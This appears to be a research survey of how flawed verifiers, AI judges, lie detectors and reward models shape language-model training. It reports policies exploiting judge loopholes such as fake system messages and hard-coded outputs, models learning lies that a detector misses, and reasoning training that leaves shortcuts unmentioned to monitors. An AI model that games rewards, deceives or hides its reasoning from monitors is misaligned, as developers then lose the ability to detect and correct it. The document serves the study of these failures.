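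How the errors fall within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results of every program in a group. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, which is $J$ again. The average score on validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run at 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, but was substantially lower at 40% noise and above. The confidence interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

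Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the results of individual programs lowered the final score more than reversing those of whole groups. At 10% noise, the score was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals, compared with 0.884 without noise, although some of these figures come from only two runs. If all eight programs in a group fail, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, whereas reversing one result creates a single false pass, which GRPO strongly reinforces.

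In these experiments, the errors changed each time a prompt came up, so no wrong program passed consistently. Plesner and colleagues note that this setup does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

### Systematic errors give the policy something to learn

A feedback source with a high $J$ can still consistently reward one kind of wrong output. Suppose that 20% of the policy's programs are correct, 1% hard-code the expected outputs and 79% are wrong in other ways, and that the test suite accepts all programs of the first two kinds and rejects the rest. Its false-positive rate is 1.25% and $J$ is almost 0.99. The average reward is 0.21, so a program that hard-codes the outputs scores 0.79 above average, exactly as much as a correct one. Wrong programs as a whole score below average, as $J$ implies, but training still reinforces the ones that hard-code the outputs.

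In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such blind spots into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the correct answer is always known. Each training step used 256 responses, four per problem, and the main runs lasted 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of new problems answered correctly after training.

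| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a certain polite opener | 64.3 | 54.3 |
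| Accepts any response containing a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. Random errors mostly caused delay, as did rejecting one format, because the policy soon learned to use another. The systematic false acceptances caused plateaus and collapses.

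When near misses were accepted as correct, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then received the same reward, and learning plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halved the tolerated range and lowered the initial false-positive rate, but it made the results worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

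The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With the polite opener, the model added the word and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. With the programming term, it wrote code that was never run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

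They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 more times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Share of initial responses with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse, while a rarer one died out and did no harm. Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or fairly rare, because training on correct answers made them more frequent anyway.

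For a policy to exploit a trigger, the trigger must also work reliably and appear in the policy's outputs. When the programming term led the verifier to accept an answer only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and accuracy came close to that of the clean run. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the term trained as if the verifier were perfect.

Systematic rejections are usually less dangerous, since the policy gets more reward by avoiding them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. The switch is still a problem for a developer who wanted English. And if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject.

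These blind spots were artificial and the task was simple. The outcomes were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, so they do not seem to be accidents of a particular run. Occasionally scoring with a perfect verifier reduced the damage but usually did not remove the trigger.

### Why studies of noise disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the conclusion that models can learn well from bad labels. They examined a mathematics dataset from earlier work whose reference answers were all supposedly wrong, because they were a model's own mistakes. They found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original check had marked an equivalent expression as wrong.

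Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers from a training set and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong ones that remained. On three sets of mathematics benchmarks, it scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. Using random numbers as reference answers reduced accuracy further, to below the model's accuracy before training.

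A wrong reference answer, unlike a random flip, rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Suppose the reference answer to a question is 12 and the true answer is 15. The checker rejects every 15 and accepts every 12, so $J$ is negative on this question even if it is high across the dataset. If 12 is also the model's most common mistake, the policy will often earn the reward. Zhu and Kang found that average rewards during training were 149% higher with the wrong reference answers than with the correct ones.

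Real human errors did similar harm. In a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 62% contained mistakes. Across five models, training on the uncorrected sample gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected one.

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of noise. Studies that find noise tolerable mostly flip rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. With 50% wrong reference answers, Zhu and Kang's best methods lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues called their results robust when a different model lost about 4 points on the same benchmark with 40% of rewards reversed.

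Training settings explain some of the remaining differences. One study in the review found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from purely random flips. It used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no limit on the probability ratio. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. A developer therefore can't take a tolerable error rate from one study and apply it to a run with other settings.

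A systematic error can also persist without growing. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP, a public set of Python exercises. The original tests average about three per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them every time. One group of runs used these tests as the reward, and an otherwise identical group used about 100 automatically generated tests per exercise.

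The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new exercises, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 on that gap. Wrong programs made up about the same share of the rewards at step 400 as at the start, and that share did not grow in a continuation to twice as many steps. Only about half of the supposedly wrong programs had real bugs when inspected, so the weak tests were less faulty than they first appeared.

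The wrong programs seem to have had no common feature that training could reinforce. In the largest category of errors, all 55 programs differed from one another, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Hard-coding the test results would be a more serious problem, because the same trick works on many tasks. Zhang studied only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, and a more capable model might find such a trick.

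Gupta and Joshi reserve the term "exploitable" for a systematic false acceptance that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In the studies they review, these errors cause plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

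### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

A developer who has found ten flaws in an AI judge would like to know which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from how often the starting policy produces a pattern, which they call its propensity, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

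$N$ is the number of responses in a training step, so exposure is the expected number of wrong rewards the pattern receives per step at the start of training. With 256 responses a step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of $256 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 2.3$. If the policy produces the pattern only once in 100,000 responses, its exposure is below 0.003 even if the judge always accepts it.

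Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They tested 14 types of pattern that earlier work had found to fool such judges, including answers made only of symbols, fake system messages, unsupported claims to be correct, and introductions to reasoning that never follows. The model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to reinforce within 300 steps.

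They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with examples of the patterns. Each pattern appeared at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and they rotated the rates across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every rate. The judge treats a given pattern the same way in all three models, so this design separates the effect of propensity from the effect of the judge.

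The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that contained it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The table's last column, calculated over 24 of the runs, gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

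| Predictor | Ranked the first exploited pattern top | Chance of correct ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Choosing between two related judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers would have favored the one that policies exploited more often. The judges' accuracies were 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Ordinary answers contain almost none of the patterns that policies exploit, so a judge can score well on them and still accept a fake system message.

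The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation on the hard problems alone, and none showed it on the easy problems alone. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

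Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response, and the same is true of correct answers under random noise. Replacing the false-positive rate with a measure of this difference in acceptance rates raised the chance of correct ordering from 0.974 to 0.993.

Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step $s$ at which it began as a function of the exposure $x$ and obtained $\ln s = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$. For the example's exposure of 2.3, the fit gives a start at about step 120, with a 90% range of roughly 64 to 222. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

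Six further runs used fine-tuning data with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each run, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. In three of these runs, the other pattern later took over. The judge accepted it more often, which became an advantage once most responses contained the first pattern. Fixing a single flaw did not help much. In two runs, a rule rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had the original.

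The cutoff of 1.92 is unlikely to apply elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues found the phrase in 5.9% of initial responses, and it earned about 15 rewards a step, yet it died out. Their model quickly learned to solve most of the problems, so a response with the phrase soon scored little better than average. Lyu and colleagues also had to know the patterns in advance and plant them. An exposure-based audit can rank the flaws a developer has found, but a larger policy may discover others during training.

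### Why the same errors cannot spread in fixed data

In live training, the policy learns from responses it writes itself, so an error that training reinforces appears more often and is rewarded more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this loop for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If the share of responses it accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the wrong share of those accepted rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves but correct responses fall from 45% of all responses to 42%.

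Their condition for the wrong share of accepted responses to grow is

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $h$ is that wrong share. The vectors $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which changing the parameters most increases the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $h$ if the directions stay the same, which creates the feedback loop. However, $h$ falls if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second. The analysis assumes plain gradient ascent on the acceptance rate, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

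Fixed data breaks this loop because the number of wrong labels doesn't grow during training. If an AI judge has labelled 3,000 pairs of programs and wrongly preferred a program with a reassuring comment in 30 of them, there are still 30 such labels after ten passes through the data. In live training, the pattern with an exposure of 2.3 would produce about 115 wrong rewards per step once it appeared in half of the responses.

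The policy can still learn from the 30 labels. DPO raises the probability of the comments in those pairs, and the policy may start writing similar comments in programs outside the dataset. But as the policy fits a label, DPO gives that pair less weight, and no new pairs are added to raise the probability further.

Labels that contradict the rest of the data gain weight during training. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong at random, and the policy learns from the others to favour the better response by an implicit reward of 2. Each correctly labelled pair then has a weight of about 0.12 and each mislabelled pair about 0.88, so the mislabelled pairs carry about 7% of the total weight instead of 1%. This is one reason not to train for too long on a small dataset.

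Random errors need not ruin a preference dataset, however. Suppose the grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is used to build pairs, each matching an accepted answer with a randomly chosen rejected one. About 41% of the pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one, and only 2% rank a wrong answer above a right one. In the rest, both answers are right or both are wrong.

This protection comes from training offline, not from having fixed labels. Zhu and Kang's reference answers never changed, but their policy generated new responses throughout training and could match the wrong ones more and more often. A reward model trained on the 3,000 pairs would likewise apply the judge's preference for reassuring comments to every new program.

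Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the recorded prompts, responses and verifier decisions whether any accepted responses are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were correct. Finding out requires another source of judgments. With fixed data, experts can check a sample of the labels before training, and their estimate of the error rate stays valid for the whole run. With live scoring, they have to keep checking new samples as the policy changes.

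## One imperfect detector in online and offline training

Researchers can vary a lie detector's reliability as a feedback source by changing its threshold, which determines how many lies it misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set thresholds that caught from about 35% to more than 99% of lies. They used the detector to label a fixed preference dataset, then trained policies on the labels both offline, with DPO, and online, with GRPO.

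### Labelling with a lie detector

The experiment simulates a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't notice convincing lies, so they prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers prefer the truth but can't review everything, so they see only the responses that the detector flags.

The dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples written by language models. Each contains background facts, a question from a user, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts.

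Their detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it processes a response. They trained it on 3,250 examples with true labels, about as many as the 3,000 expert judgments in the coding case. It could catch most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful responses, but catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of truthful ones.

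Cundy and Gleave then labelled another 58,500 examples without hiring labellers. They assigned a reward of 2 to an uncaught lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a caught lie, and used these rewards to sample each preference from the Bradley-Terry model.

An uncaught lie is therefore preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. For a caught lie, which scores 2 less than the truth, the model gives $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%, but the paper reports 5% in the main text and in an appendix. This may be a mistake, since 5% fits a reward difference of 3, which is the gap between a caught and an uncaught lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

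If the detector catches 70% of lies, the expected share of pairs in which the lie wins is

$$0.7 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.73 \approx 0.30.$$

With the paper's 5%, the share would be about 25%. Either way, most labels rank the truthful answer first.

The average reward also seems to discourage lying. At a detection rate of $t$, the average reward for lying is $2 - 3t$, which is −0.1 at 70%, compared with 1 for telling the truth. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would gain from lying only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. At 70%, a policy gains only if it can find the lies that the detector misses, which is possible because the detector's errors are systematic.

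The same arithmetic shows why a developer might want such a detector. Checking responses at random would remove the incentive to lie only if the expensive labellers reviewed more than a third of them. Cundy and Gleave consider a case in which a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector trained on 300 examples catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful responses. The expensive labellers would then review about 18,000 responses, or 15%, including those needed to train the detector. This saving depends on the policy not learning to evade the detector.

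### What DPO and GRPO learned from the same labels

Both arms started with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which produced the reference policy. The DPO arm then trained directly on the labelled pairs. The GRPO arm trained a reward model on the same pairs, then used it to score groups of eight new responses to each prompt. After training, GPT-4o judged whether the policies' answers to new prompts were deceptive. Its verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time.

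GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, but policies that deceived in over 85% of responses when it caught less than about 75%. The paper is inconsistent about where this change happens, giving about 70% and about 60% in other passages. DPO policies deceived in under 25% of responses at realistic detection rates, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

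Cundy and Gleave describe three of the policies in more detail, using 100 prompts. The third column below uses the same calculation as the 30% above.

| Training | Lies caught during labelling | Pairs in which the lie won | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The second policy lied far more often than lies were preferred in its labels. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to GRPO trying several answers to the same prompt and getting direct feedback on which ones score well. DPO has only one fixed pair per prompt, so it has difficulty learning what distinguishes a lie the detector misses from one it catches, and mostly learns how often lies are preferred overall.

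The 25% ceiling for DPO is close to Llama's deception rate before any of this training, which was about 22%. Those lies were typically harmless or told where the context said that somebody was forcing the assistant to lie. DPO therefore left the model about as honest as before, or somewhat more honest, even though the labels rewarded uncaught lies.

Neither arm consulted the detector or the simulated labellers again after labelling, so the labels were fixed in both. The GRPO policy still learned to exploit the detector's misses, because a reward model trained on those labels scored every new response. Labelling a dataset once therefore gives no protection by itself. A developer who wants the protection that DPO had here would also need to avoid optimizing the policy against a proxy that is trained on the labels and scores new responses.

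### KL strength and a better reward model

The reference policy in this experiment was fairly honest, so a stronger KL penalty should favour honesty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO policies gave undetected lies in about 90% of responses if the KL coefficient $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

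The default $\beta$ of 0.1 can't explain that honesty by itself. If the reward model had reproduced the labelling rewards exactly, an uncaught lie would have scored 1 more than the truth, and the optimal policy would have multiplied the odds of telling it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model failed to learn that uncaught lies earn more because its training data contained too few of them. At a detection rate of 95%, only about 2,900 of the 58,500 pairs contain an uncaught lie, compared with about 25,000 at 57%.

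A more accurate reward model should then make matters worse, because it also reproduces the detector's mistakes more accurately. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the rewards themselves instead of the preferences, so that it learned directly which lies the detector had caught. With this model, GRPO policies became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the model trained on preferences.

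This may not be the whole explanation. As the detector's true-positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of uncaught lies that the second reward model recognized rose from about 35% to about 55%, and the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model could have caused the whole increase in deception.

Changing $\beta$ made no significant difference for DPO, and deception stayed below 10% even with a very weak penalty. Cundy and Gleave see this as further evidence that DPO is safer. But they ran the test only with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and GRPO was not very sensitive to $\beta$ with that detector either. The test therefore doesn't show what DPO would do with a weak penalty and a poor detector.

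### How far the result extends

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, in which every pair contains a truthful answer and a lie. Real preference data mostly compares answers that differ in other ways. Their simulated labellers followed a formula that didn't account for helpfulness, so the experiment can't measure how much DPO's honesty might reduce answer quality. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and results from smaller models of 1 and 3 billion showed no clear trend with size.

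The comparison probably depends most on the starting model being honest. If DPO keeps a policy close to its starting model, it will look safe when that model is honest and might look much worse when that model often lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found some support for this in online training. Across their runs, the reference policy's deception rate predicted the final policy's about as well as the reward model's preference for uncaught lies did.

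Their follow-up extended the online half of the experiment to models of up to 405 billion parameters, holding the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the largest. Larger reward models were often better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for uncaught lies, but larger reference policies lied less, which seems to have outweighed this. The follow-up did not include DPO, so nobody has yet shown that the gap between offline and online training persists at this scale.

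A developer also can't assume that a detector's measured accuracy will hold on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on responses written mainly by other models, then applied it to responses from the model from which the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained. At thresholds that caught nearly all lies, it also flagged more than half of the truthful responses. In the original scheme, each false alarm takes up an expensive labeller's time.

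Both studies also tried skipping the expensive labellers and rejecting whatever the detector flagged. Deception rates were similar overall, although in Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs one policy lied considerably more at a detection rate of 95%. They suspect the rejected truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about how the detector behaves.

Both studies' results are about labels and the reward models trained on them. Neither study used the detector to score the policy's new responses directly, as a live source would.

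### Keeping a signal out of training

Cundy and Gleave could tell that their GRPO policies were lying only because GPT-4o's verdicts were not used in training. Most of the lies passed the detector that had helped to label the data, so a developer who relied on that detector would have concluded that the policy was honest. A developer can therefore reserve a feedback source for evaluation instead of querying it during training or using it to label fixed data. Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring with a signal that training has not used.

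A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical argument for using a detector to validate models rather than to train them. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer trains without the test, discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from the setup, but the post describes the 10% figure as a guess about how training behaves.

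Discarding models that fail the test is expensive, because only 18% pass and the developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes. The test also helps much less if alignment is rare. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models pass twice as often as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post objects that the methods' chances of working are unlikely to be independent, since alignment may be easy enough that most of them work or hard enough that none do. In either case, choosing among them achieves little.

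Selection also involves optimization, because a developer who adjusts the next run based on test results gradually fits the models to the test. The post argues that in practice this does much less damage than training on the test directly. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. An expert judgment withheld from the dataset can't teach the policy anything, so the developer has to weigh better measurement against better training.

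Many language models write out a chain of thought before answering. This reasoning can reveal that a model is about to take a shortcut, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem, and developers often try to keep that signal in reserve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates the effect of training on this reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

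During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

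Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the evidence comes from only one small run.

Training on such a signal doesn't always backfire. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in 2025, reports that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned models as long as the optimization is light. According to Cundy and Gleave, the same work also found that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. A developer who trains against the monitor for the early benefit may therefore lose the ability to tell when that benefit ends.

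A signal can become less informative even if it is kept out of the reward. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make them better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A developer who keeps a signal out of the reward therefore still needs to check it from time to time against judgments from a source known to be reliable.

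## How learned reward models lose accuracy during training

In the lie-detector experiment, the reward model carried the detector's misses into online training. Reward models also make their own errors, even when every label is correct, and these errors grow as training changes what the policy writes.

### Why optimization finds the overrated responses

Suppose that a program with $n$ input checks has a true quality of $10n - n^2$, which rises until $n = 5$ and then falls. The experts label programs with zero to four checks, in equal numbers. If the reward model can only fit a straight line, the best fit to these labels is $6n + 2$, which ranks all the labeled programs correctly. But it gives a program with ten checks a score of 62, well above any program in the data, although its true quality is zero.

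More labels on the same kinds of program would not help, because the best-fitting line would still have a slope of 6. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this more generally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training it on unlimited comparisons from the reference policy yields the best approximation for that policy's responses, but usually not for the responses the policy gives after its first update. Optimizing against it may therefore miss the best policy.

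Neural networks are much more flexible than a straight line, but they also have to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and his coauthors had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

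As with other graders, overrating a response usually does more harm than underrating it, because training makes overrated responses more common. Even random noise causes some overrating among the responses that training selects. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. A response that scores 1 point above average then has an expected quality $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ points above average. Selecting for the score still improves quality, but by less than the score rises. Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes, as it does for the program with ten checks.

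### The overoptimization law

To measure the fall, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

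$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly true reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. The slope is zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and natural logarithms, the peak is at $d = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$:

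| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

The policy has made over 80% of the possible gain by a KL divergence of 25, so stopping there gives up less than 20% of it. If training continues to a KL divergence of 786, the policy loses all of its gain, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues ran the experiments on GPT-3 models and chose the formula because it fitted their curves. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More labels generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A developer with 3,000 expert judgments would be only just above that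 threshold.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain, which they find is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. In their model, optimization amounts to picking the best of many random candidates. The expected maximum of $m$ normally distributed draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. A KL budget of $K$ lets the policy choose among about $e^K$ candidates, but $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses. For 3,000 comparisons, $\log 6{,}000$ is about 8.7, and a larger budget than that adds nothing except room for error.

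In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gain closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the square-root form is right, going from 3,000 labels to 30,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 13%. The figure of 8.7 is not a usable budget for reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

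### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization also affects DPO, which does not score new responses. They studied summarization with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

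With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The law for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the fit is not strong evidence for that exact formula. The smallest model declined soonest. Win rates fell less with IPO, which penalizes an excessive margin between the two responses, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

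In online training, a new response becomes more common when the reward model scores it too highly. In offline training, nothing scores the new response, but its probability can still rise because the DPO loss constrains only the labelled pairs. Contradictory labels constrain the policy even less. If response 1 is labelled better than response 2 in one comparison and worse in another, the loss is lowest whenever the policy has changed both probabilities by the same factor, even if it has cut both almost to zero and moved that probability to new responses.

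DPO's implicit reward can also extrapolate badly. Because this reward is computed from the policy, any such error is already a change in the policy's behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models, and models under tighter KL limits, relied more on response length, which is an easy feature to learn. Penalizing length did not remove the decline in win rates, so length was not the only cause.

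Training statistics don't reliably show when the policy's quality peaks. The DPO loss and the policy's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the quality of its summaries. Offline training avoids repeatedly rewarding an overrated response, but developers still need an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop.

### What new labels repair

The most direct fix is to label responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model. If the policy in the example now writes five to nine checks and the experts judge some of those programs, the best-fitting line through the new data subtracts 4 points per check. The next round of training teaches the policy to write fewer checks.

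In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they optimized a policy against one model, the two models' scores agreed at first, but later the unused model gave lower scores than the other. They attributed the problem to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. About once a week, they therefore collected comparisons of responses from their best policies, mixed them with the old data, and trained new reward models and policies.

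A benefit remained in a controlled comparison that used equal numbers of labels. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other's learned from the same number, split equally among data from the early models, best-of-$n$ selection and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Predicting people's preferences also got harder as responses improved. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early comparisons but only 67% of those from the trained policies.

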